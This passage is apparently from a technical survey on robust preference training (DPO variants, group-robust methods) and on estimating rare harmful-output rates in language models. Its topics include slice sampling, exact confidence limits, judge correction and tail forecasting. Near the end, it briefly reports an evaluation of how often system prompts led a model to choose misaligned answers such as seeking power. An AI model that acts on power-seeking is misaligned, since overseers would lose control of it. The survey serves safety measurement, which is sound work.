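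With 4,096-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, β = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is vacuous below about 280 billion comparisons. A wide KL ball can also violate the assumption that λ is positive. A ball of radius 3 contains the training distribution restricted to any slice that makes up 5% of it. If some feature never differs between the two responses in that slice, λ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

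Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out that the proof wrongly applies a bound for a fixed policy to one chosen from the data, the same error as in the earlier example of testing 1,000 policies. Their own proof covers all parameter settings at once and gives a squared error of order √(d/N), which makes the dependence on the number of features, d, explicit. Under further regularity conditions they improve this to d/N, the rate for ordinary DPO, and they state that the same argument works for WDPO and KLDPO.

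Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded one emotion and tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded another. DPO's performance fell sharply, while both robust versions stayed stable. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preferences. KLDPO (τ = 0.01), one of the robust versions, beat DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62 on IFEval) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but did worse on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44).

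The DPO baseline may have been weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different data. It scored about 0.75 on IFEval and 0.20 on mathematics, close to the KLDPO results.

### Distributionally robust RLHF

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses changes in the prompt distribution. It uses a total-variation ball first to fit the reward model and then to train the policy, and it also gives a robust version of DPO.

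For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that give the highest weighted loss, then takes a gradient step on that loss. This moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 64 with ρ = 0.2, the highest-loss comparison gets about 14 times its usual weight and the 12 lowest get none. The policy stage does the same with prompts, giving more weight to those where the reward minus the KL penalty is lowest.

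Mandal and colleagues state that, with linear rewards, the reward model's robust loss comes within ε of its minimum after about 1/ε² steps, with batches of about 1/ε² comparisons. They give the same rates for robust DPO. For the policy stage of RLHF, the number of steps grows only as log(1/ε), but each batch needs about 1/ε⁴ samples.

The batch size stated in these results can't be sufficient for total variation in general, because it doesn't depend on how rare the highest-loss comparisons are. The worst distribution puts a weight of ρ on the highest loss in the population, even if comparisons with that loss are too rare to appear in any batch. Suppose almost all comparisons push a single parameter up, and an extremely rare kind pushes it down equally hard. At ρ = 0.3, the robust loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the parameter is 0.85. Training that never samples the rare kind pushes the parameter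 to its upper limit, and if that limit is 2, the robust loss is 0.73.

The policy theorem also assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps some minimum weight. Under total variation, this assumption fails once ρ times the batch size reaches 1, because the best prompts then lose all their weight. The experiments use a reweighted form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, instead of the theorem's algorithm.

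Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on a large mixture of preference data and tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. At ρ = 0.2, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat comparisons. The average over four categories rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. On MT-Bench, robust DPO improved more, from 61.1 to 64.4 at ρ = 0.4, while robust PPO was mostly within a point of ordinary PPO.

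### Group-robust preference optimisation

If developers know which groups they want to protect, they can minimise the loss on the worst one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, introduced this approach for DPO and IPO. The groups can be populations of annotators, or topics and types of prompt. The prompt includes the group's name or description, so the policy can respond differently to each group. With $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the comparisons from group g, the objective is

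$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g) = \min_\pi \max_{\alpha}\sum_g \alpha_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where the weights α are nonnegative and add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison from the N in the dataset. If it belongs to group g, which has $N_g$ comparisons, the algorithm multiplies $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the policy, scaled by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

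The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often, so the logarithm of each group's weight rises on average by η times the group's loss at each step, before rescaling. If two groups start with equal weights and one group's loss stays 0.2 higher than the other's, that group has about 88% of the weight after 1,000 steps with η = 0.01.

When the loss is convex, which in practice means training only the final layer, the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and its minimum shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps.

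Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary IPO. Only the second and fifth groups gained weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so this would show that a group can be hard without being rare.

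Jian and Yang's TPO extends the method to uncertainty within each group. In its worst case, the group weights change, prompt embeddings move slightly, and each label flips with probability up to ρ. The label flips add ρ·max(βh, 0) to the DPO loss, where βh is the implicit reward margin. The best margin is then log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, instead of infinity.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and trains for the worst group, but it uses reasoning tasks instead of preference data.

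### Convergence and performance on new data

The guarantees above concern two separate questions: whether the optimiser minimises the robust loss, and whether the result on a sample is close to the population result.

| Work | What approaches its target | As what grows | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, reward model and DPO | Robust loss | Training steps, with larger batches | $T^{-1/2}$ |
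| Ramesh and colleagues | Worst-group loss | Training steps | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Xu and colleagues | Parameters | Comparisons | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| Sahu and Wells, faster result | Parameters | Comparisons | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Jian and Yang | Parameters | Comparisons in the smallest group | $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$ |

When the algorithm repeatedly draws batches from a fixed dataset, the first two results apply only to that dataset, which a policy could memorise. If every batch contained new comparisons, the same kind of result could also apply to the population.

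The other three results concern the population, but they bound the distance to the parameters that minimise the robust loss, and even that minimum may be high. They limit the loss in a new use only if the new distribution lies inside the chosen set. For the DPO versions, the limit applies to the loss on labelled pairs, not on the policy's own responses.

Jian and Yang's rate depends on the smallest group because estimating the worst-group loss accurately requires an accurate estimate of every group's loss. A group that makes up 0.1% of a dataset of 60,000 comparisons has 60 comparisons. Halving the bound on the parameter error would require about 960 from that group.

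### Large models can fit every group

Reweighting has little effect if the policy already fits all its training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this with large networks for images and natural language inference. When the average training loss is close to zero, so is the worst group's, and that group's remaining failures appear only on new data. Combining group weights with a stronger penalty on the parameters, or with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

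DPO can have the same problem, because a flexible policy can push the loss on every comparison towards zero. If all the losses are between 0 and 0.01, KLDPO's weights at τ = 0.05 differ by a factor of at most 1.22. But preference training often stops before the losses get this small. Xu and colleagues trained their smallest Llama model with the robust methods for two epochs, when ordinary DPO also did best.

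In one experiment on preference-trained models, Jian and Yang divided comparisons about emotions into six groups by clustering embeddings, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When TPO uses only its group weights, it reduces to the method of Ramesh and colleagues. This version's worst-group accuracy was within 1.3 points of ordinary DPO's in all five test settings for both models.

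Perturbing the prompt embeddings, which acts as regularisation, helped more. When the mixture of groups changed, it raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 80.4%, compared with 76.8% for group weights alone. This fits the explanation of Sagawa and colleagues, but the reported results don't show how well the models fitted each training group. In the same setting, WDPO raised worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen but lowered it by 2.6 points for Llama.

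### Wrong labels look like hard prompts

Weights based on the loss do not distinguish comparisons the policy has not learned from comparisons with wrong labels, because both can have a high loss.

Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random and the policy learns the same margin on every comparison. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of log 19, about 2.9. At that margin, KLDPO with τ = 1 gives each wrong label 19 times the weight of a correct one, so the wrong labels get half the total weight. Training then reduces the margin until the opposing gradients from correct and wrong labels balance, at 2.9 × τ/(1 + τ). This is 1.5 for τ = 1 and 0.27 for τ = 0.1, so a few wrong labels can remove most of the margin the policy would have learned.

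The same thing can happen to groups. If 40% of one group's labels are wrong, no policy can bring that group's expected DPO loss below 0.67, and an untrained policy starts at 0.69. Another group with 10% wrong labels could reach 0.33, but lowering its loss below 0.67 would not improve the worst-group objective.

One approach is to design the uncertainty set around label errors. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which uses DRO to reduce the influence of wrong preference labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which keeps the prompts and responses fixed and allows only the preference probability to change. If annotators prefer the first response with probability q, the worst case shifts q by at most √(ρq(1 − q)), in whichever direction raises the loss. The shift is zero when annotators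 are unanimous. For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, a policy that favours the first response is trained as if the probability were 0.56.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback with artificially flipped labels. The table shows how often a reward model scored the policy's response above the dataset's preferred response.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
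|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The larger radius helped only when 60% of the labels were flipped. Most labels then favour the worse response, so a method can do better by learning less from them. In a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% with clean labels to 64% with 30% flipped, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%. There is no obvious reason why noise would help DPO-PRO this much, so the results may vary considerably between runs.

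Jian and Yang also tested targeted errors by flipping the labels on which a reward model was most confident. Dr. DPO did well when few labels were flipped, and TPO did best when many were. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO did best, and it explicitly corrects for random flips.

Restricting the set to labels removes protection against changes in the prompts. Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty about prompts shrinks with more data, because developers control which prompts they collect. But more data from the training distribution reduces uncertainty only about that distribution, not about what users will ask in a new setting.

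### The cost to common prompts

A wide set can make the policy worse on ordinary prompts, because training concentrates on a few unusual comparisons. For this reason, Kim and colleagues object to balls around the joint distribution. Mandal and colleagues' results show the effect clearly for reward models but not for DPO.

| Radius ρ | Reward model, ordinary chat | Reward model, average | DPO, training distribution | DPO, MT-Bench |
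|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

At ρ = 1, all the weight in each batch goes to the comparison with the highest loss. The reward model then does badly even on ordinary chat, but the DPO policy does better than usual on its own training distribution. Reweighting may have caused this gain by changing how quickly or how far the policy trained. Robustness to changed prompts doesn't explain it, since the prompts came from the same distribution as in training.

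Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the worst group can harm average performance. They propose an objective with an adjustable trade-off between the two, but leave the choice of trade-off to future work. Their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult.

Developers can also use a narrower ball, but they need some way to choose its radius. Mandal and colleagues found the best radius for reward models, ρ = 0.2, by comparing scores on the benchmark itself. Developers can't do this without prompts from the new use. If they have some, they can estimate how common each slice is and choose a set that covers the shift they observe, or collect preference labels for those prompts and train on them directly.

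## How can a rare or severe slice be measured apart from the average?

Random test prompts provide little information about a rare slice. If a slice makes up 0.1% of prompts, 1,200 random prompts will include none from it about 30% of the time. To measure how a policy performs on the slice, developers have to sample it separately. If they can't name the dangerous prompts in advance, they can measure CVaR over prompts instead, but that estimate can be badly wrong if they draw too few responses per prompt.

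### A procedure for named slices

1. Define the slices, the loss and the confidence level before looking at any results. The slices must not overlap, and a final slice contains all remaining prompts.
2. Estimate each slice's share of the population from a large set of unlabelled prompts.
3. Draw a separate random sample of prompts from each slice.
4. Report a measured loss and an interval for each slice, corrected for the number of slices.
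5. Weight the slices by their population shares only when calculating the average.

Defining the slices in advance prevents false discoveries. Suppose a policy fails on 2% of prompts of every kind, and a developer sorts 1,000 results into 50 arbitrary groups of 20. About 95% of the time, at least one group will have two or more failures, an apparent failure rate of 10% or higher. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to approve AI agents for use in companies, also requires developers to set the loss, the tail level, the acceptable risk and the confidence level before they examine the held-out results.

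### Intervals for rare failures

If a policy fails on a slice with probability p, a test on n independent prompts has no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 prompts from a slice produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the slice's failure rate is 1.0%. If the slice makes up 0.1% of all prompts, a random sample of about 300,000 prompts will contain 300 from the slice on average. Developers need about 330,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least 300.

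The Clopper–Pearson method extends this calculation to tests with failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate p at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For 300 prompts, the limit is 1.6% with one failure, 2.1% with two and 2.6% with three.

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of 7.1 percentage points for 300 prompts, however few failures there are. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson limit as about twice as tight for rare failures, but after 300 prompts without a failure it is seven times as tight. With no failures, the advantage grows with the sample, because the Clopper–Pearson limit falls as 1/n and Hoeffding's margin only as 1/√n. A 95% Clopper–Pearson limit holds at least 95% of the time, not exactly 95% as the paper states, because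 failures come in whole numbers. If the true rate is 0.5%, the limit always holds for a sample of 300, because its lowest possible value is 1.0%.

*READY or Not* instead uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results. This doesn't work when a test has no failures, because every resample also has none and the upper limit is zero. The paper does require developers to report how many observations the tail estimate is based on. If there are too few for a precise limit, developers must give a verdict of "insufficient evidence" and may not relax the threshold. An exact limit would make this rule easier to apply, because it stays high when the sample is small.

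All these calculations treat prompts as independent draws from the slice. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten questions, the test may provide little more information than ten prompts would.

### Correcting for the number of slices

If a developer calculates a separate 95% limit for each of 20 slices, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of slices, as in the earlier bound for M candidates. For 20 slices, this raises the limit after 300 prompts per slice without a failure from 1.0% to 2.0%, and returning to 1% takes about 600 prompts per slice. The limit rises slowly as more slices are added, reaching 2.5% for 100 slices with 300 prompts each.

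This example uses four slices, with 300 prompts from each and one response per prompt. The upper limits hold simultaneously for all four slices with 95% confidence.

| Slice | Share of prompts | Failures in 300 | Measured rate | Upper limit | Estimated failures per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.1% | 30 | 10% | 15% | 100 |
| Self-harm | 1% | 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Medical | 4% | 6 | 2% | 4.7% | 800 |
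| All other | 94.9% | 3 | 1% | 3.2% | 9,490 |

The average failure rate, weighted by each slice's share of the population, is 1.04%. Counting all 1,200 prompts equally would give 3.25%, because weapons and medical prompts make up a much larger share of the test than of the population. The self-harm slice had no failures, but its upper limit is still about 145 failures per million prompts.

Sampling each slice equally makes the average less precise. Its standard error is 0.55 percentage points here, compared with 0.29 for 1,200 random prompts. Adding 900 prompts to the largest slice would reduce the error to 0.27 without affecting the results for the other slices.

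### Keeping frequency apart from harm

Weapons failures make up only 1% of the failures in the table, so eliminating them would reduce the average only from 1.04% to 1.03%. But if each one does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure, they account for about 91% of the expected harm.

This calculation multiplies a slice's share, its failure rate and the harm per failure. Developers should report all three numbers because they come from different kinds of evidence. Shares come from usage data and failure rates come from tests, but the harm per failure is partly a value judgement, so readers may want to substitute their own figure. If weapons prompts become three times as common in a new use, only the share changes, as long as the mix of prompts within the slice stays the same.

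### Finding prompts from a rare slice

Developers can search usage logs with a classifier, check by hand that the matches belong to the slice, and test the policy on 300 of them, instead of generating and judging responses to 300,000 random prompts. If the classifier finds only 80% of the slice, the measured failure rate applies only to that 80%. The prompts it misses may have unusual wording, and the policy may handle them worse.

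If logs are unavailable, people can write prompts for the slice. The interval then applies to prompts these people would write, which may be harder or easier than those of real users.

### Two opposite biases in CVaR

Developers can measure CVaR over prompts without named slices, but they have to estimate both the mean loss L(x) on each prompt and which prompts are worst.

When L(x) is known exactly for each sampled prompt, the sample CVaR tends to be too low. Lee and colleagues trace this to the minimum in CVaR's definition. For any fixed threshold c, the sample value of the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula equals its population value on average. But the sample CVaR uses the threshold that minimises the expression on that sample, and the average of these minimums can't exceed the population minimum.

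Drawing only a few responses per prompt has the opposite effect. Some prompts then look bad only because the policy happened to give a bad response, and the calculation selects the prompts that look worst. CVaR is a convex function of the losses, so by Jensen's inequality, adding mean-zero errors can raise it on average but not lower it.

The two policies compared earlier show how large these biases can be. At a = 0.01, CVaR over prompts is 1 for policy A, which always fails on the same 1% of prompts, and 0.01 for policy B, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt.

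A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish policy A from policy B. With 1,000 prompts and F failures, the measured CVaR is F/10, capped at 1. By the author's calculation from binomial probabilities, it averages 0.88 for both policies, which is too low for A and far too high for B. With 100 responses per prompt, B's measured CVaR averages 0.04, while A's remains at 0.88.

### Dividing responses between prompts

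The next table, also the author's calculation, shows the average measured CVaR at a = 0.01 for different ways of dividing 100,000 responses.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Policy A (true value 1) | Policy B (true value 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Sampling more prompts improves the estimate for A, because the sample is more likely to contain enough of the prompts A fails on. For B, it helps to sample more responses per prompt, which reduces the noise that makes harmless prompts look bad. A developer who doesn't know which kind of policy they have should choose a balance between the two.

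The best split therefore differs from the best split for the mean. If the budget limits only the total number of responses, one response per prompt is best under Tang and colleagues' bound for the mean, but here it gives the largest error for B.

Testing in two rounds can remove the upward bias. Developers draw a few responses to every prompt, select the fraction a that looks worst, and draw new responses to those prompts. They average the loss over the new responses only. For policy B, this estimate averages 0.01, the correct value. For other policies it tends to be too low, because the selection may miss some of the worst prompts. On average, the exact CVaR of the sampled prompts lies between the estimates from the two rounds.

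*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes a related method for workflows in which a language model takes several steps. The method first takes a uniform pilot sample and uses it to model what can happen at each step. It then uses most of the remaining queries where uncertainty has the greatest effect on the estimated CVaR, and spreads the rest uniformly. This CVaR is calculated over whole runs of a workflow, so the method doesn't distinguish prompts that tend to produce bad outcomes from runs that went badly by chance.

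### Evidence from repeated sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one response per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and an automatic judge scored the responses. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful response.

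| Model | One response (most likely token at each step) | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score with one response per request, but differ by 10 points with 10,000. In the right-hand column, a request with one harmful response in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 5,000, so the column doesn't measure how often the models cause harm.

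It is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests with no harmful responses would still appear in that column. The judge probably made fewer errors than this on Olmo-3-7B's responses, because that model's figure is low, but the error rate could differ between models.

An ordinary 95% limit on a single prompt's failure probability isn't valid if developers check it after every response and stop sampling when it looks good. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a limit that remains valid whenever sampling stops. This limit uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality, so it needs many responses when failures are rare. Even when the number of responses is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 without a failure to establish a limit of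 1%, compared with 299 for the exact method.

### Automatic judges on rare slices

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use another model to judge responses. A judge that works well on average can be inaccurate on a rare slice. For example, if a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good responses, it would flag 3.8% of responses on a slice where the true failure rate is 1%, and nearly four in five of those flags would be false. A judge that caught only 20% of failures and raised no false alarms would flag 0.2% of responses on the same slice.

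Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors with a small number of human labels. Let f be the judge's score for a response and Y the human's. For slice g, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L_g = \lambda_g\,\mathrm{mean}_{\text{all}}(f) + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{labelled}}(Y - \lambda_g f)$$

The first term uses every prompt in the slice that the judge has scored. The second uses only the prompts with human labels, and for a fixed $\lambda_g$ it removes the judge's bias. The number $\lambda_g$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and when $\lambda_g = 0$ the estimate does not use the judge.

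*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies this correction separately in groups fixed in advance, then combines the group estimates, weighted by population share. With many judged prompts, the best $\lambda_g$ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. This choice multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores within the group.

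That correlation tends to be low when failures are rare, because most flags are then false. With the judge that has an 80% detection rate and 3% false alarms, 300 human labels give about the same precision as 540 would without the judge if the true failure rate is 5%, but only about the same as 360 if it is 1%.

In one experiment, Fisch and colleagues estimated how often summaries in the Seahorse dataset were fully supported by the source document. With their method, 300 human labels gave about as narrow an interval as 600 did without a judge. They grouped examples by the judge's score instead of by topic, and the interval was for the overall average.

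To make the average as precise as possible, the method allocates labels to each group in proportion to the group's share times the standard deviation of Y − λf within that group. With 300 labels, a slice with a 0.1% share would get about three even if its standard deviation were ten times that of the other groups. Developers who want a result for the slice therefore have to set a minimum number of labels for it.

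The intervals are also valid only as the number of labels grows large. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms but misses failures on 0.5% of a slice's prompts. A sample of 300 human-labelled prompts will include none of these about 22% of the time. The judge and human then agree on every labelled prompt, and the interval makes no allowance for missed failures. An exact binomial calculation would still allow for disagreement on up to 1% of prompts.

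### How much correction and allocation help

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested which ways of using a judge's scores reduce the number of human labels needed. They hid most of the labels in datasets where people had labelled every response, then checked how closely each method's estimate matched the average over all the labels. The data covered three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems.

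Most of the reduction in error came from a simple method that divides the responses into ten bins by judge score, samples each bin in proportion to its size, and takes a weighted average of the human labels. With a quarter of the labels, this reduced the mean squared error on the preference data by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without bins. The best possible linear correction of the kind described above reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3% across all the datasets.

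Using the judge's confidence to decide which bins get more labels was riskier. Across the 19 systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top bin as almost certainly correct, so the method cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. The same could happen on a dangerous slice where the judge is confident but wrong.

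Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from an initial batch of human labels. This improved the estimates for most of the question-answering systems, but nominal 95% intervals that also reused the initial labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Using too many bins can also cause problems. With 100 labels, one dataset had 40 bins, 30 of which received only two labels each, and five bins per task group worked better than ten.

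These results concern averages over whole datasets, so they may not hold for failure rates near 1%. They do suggest that a reasonable way to start measuring a slice is to divide it into a few bins by judge score, sample each bin in proportion to its size, and average the human labels.

### Guarantees on quantiles and tail losses

Some methods use test data to choose a system that meets a limit on its tail losses. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to choose a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer adds to every user's query. For each candidate prompt, it computes an upper bound on the whole distribution of losses that holds with a chosen confidence at any sample size. The same bound gives bounds on the value at risk (the threshold where the worst fraction of losses begins), CVaR and several other measures without further correction,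 but testing several candidates or loss functions requires a Bonferroni correction.

One experiment compared 20 system prompts for an 11-billion-parameter chatbot on 3,500 queries. A system prompt had to keep the toxicity score at or below 0.05 for at least 92.5% of responses, with 95% confidence. The selected prompt had the highest helpfulness score from a reward model among those that met this requirement. It also met the requirement on new queries, but the prompt with the highest helpfulness score overall did not.

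A binomial calculation shows roughly how strict such a requirement is. For a single candidate fixed in advance, at most 236 of the 3,500 responses (6.7%) could exceed the toxicity limit. Correcting for 20 candidates lowers the maximum to about 6.3%. The method of Zollo and colleagues is stricter still, because it limits every quantile at once. But the requirement does not limit how toxic the remaining 7.5% of responses can be. Doing so would require a limit on CVaR.

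The method also extends to a new distribution of queries. A classifier estimates the density ratio for each scored query, and the method keeps each query with probability proportional to its ratio. The remaining sample resembles the new distribution, but if the largest ratio is 50, only about one query in 50 remains. A final adjustment allows for errors in the estimated ratios.

Zollo and colleagues used this to move from ordinary chatbot queries to deliberately harmful ones. Their adjusted limit on median toxicity was 0.0154, which was valid but about 19 times the 0.0008 measured on test data. Without the adjustment for the new queries, the limit was slightly below the measured value. A tail measure would be harder to bound than a median.

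Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, filter a model's responses instead of choosing between system prompts. A machine scores each response for harm, and the system may use only those that score below a cutoff. The method sets the cutoff using human ratings of several responses to each of n sampled prompts. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses that pass, or zero if none do, so raising the cutoff can never lower the loss. The method starts from the lowest cutoff and raises it while an upper limit on CVaR stays below the target.

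The human ratings determine the limit, so a poor machine score doesn't invalidate the guarantee. But it does cause more responses to fail the filter, and the model uses more compute to generate replacements. The paper's introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample, but its main theorem holds only as the sample size n grows. The theorem also assumes that losses have a continuous distribution, which is false if many prompts have a loss of exactly zero. Two alternative versions are valid at any sample size, but they give lower cutoffs and require more compute.

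The guarantee also does not cover the way the paper suggests using the filter. During calibration, a prompt counts as a refusal with zero loss if none of its rated responses passes. But the paper suggests that a deployed system keep sampling until a response passes, so it may eventually answer such a prompt. To stay within the guarantee, the system would have to draw candidates as in calibration and refuse if none passes.

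In tests with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts, all three versions kept the measured CVaR below its target at tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a version of it retrained on biased data. The tests therefore don't show how the method performs when real people disagree.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control, an earlier method for limiting the mean loss, to CVaR and other optimised certainty equivalents. It also applies the control during training, which performed better in the paper's experiments than adding it afterwards. The guarantee requires losses that only rise or only fall as the control becomes stricter, and calibration and deployment cases that are exchangeable (their order carries no information). It therefore doesn't cover a change in the prompt distribution between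 calibration and deployment.

Overall CVaR can be low even if the policy always fails on a slice much rarer than the tail fraction, so developers who want a tail limit for such a slice need to calibrate on prompts from it. With 300 such prompts and a tail fraction of a = 0.1, the estimate depends on the worst 30.

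## How can failures too rare for a test set be estimated?

Suppose every prompt to a deployed policy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response. A test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures 99.9% of the time, but a service that answers a million prompts a day will produce one harmful response a day on average. If the response to prompt i is harmful with probability $p_i$, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is

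$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

When every $p_i$ equals p, this is $1-(1-p)^n$. For p = 10⁻⁶ it is 63% for a million prompts and 99.3% for five million.

An ordinary test can't rule out failures this rare. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows 3,000 failures in a million prompts. Developers would need about 58n test prompts without a failure to bring the upper limit on the chance of any failure in n deployed prompts down to 5%. Researchers have instead tried to extrapolate from near-misses, or to make failures more common during testing and correct for this afterwards.

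### Extrapolating from the highest test scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by replacing each prompt's pass or fail with an elicitation probability p, the chance that a random response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with p = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹ will both usually pass a test with one response each, but the first is a million times more likely to fail.

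They then convert p to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises from −2.6 at p = 10⁻⁶ to −1.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.4 at p = 0.5. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method estimates S at the i-th highest of m test scores as i/(m + 1), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$. (The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before b.) Converting this score back to a probability gives a forecast of the highest p among n deployed prompts.

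For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.001. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. A straight line in ψ means that −log p falls by a quarter again each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| One prompt in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
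| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to linear for high scores. The theory doesn't determine which of the three applies to language models. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's loss changes linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. They suggest that searching through more prompts for the worst one may follow a similar law because, like training, it is a form of optimisation.

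The fitted line also gives the share of prompts with p above some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure in n prompts. To estimate the chance of a failure, the method simulates a deployment by drawing values of p from the test data for common prompts and from the line for rarer ones. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

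In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. A second experiment measured how often different system prompts led a model to choose misaligned multiple-choice answers, such as seeking power. Their method fits a line to the top ten test scores, while the baseline fits a normal distribution to all of them. Errors are absolute, averaged, and given in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

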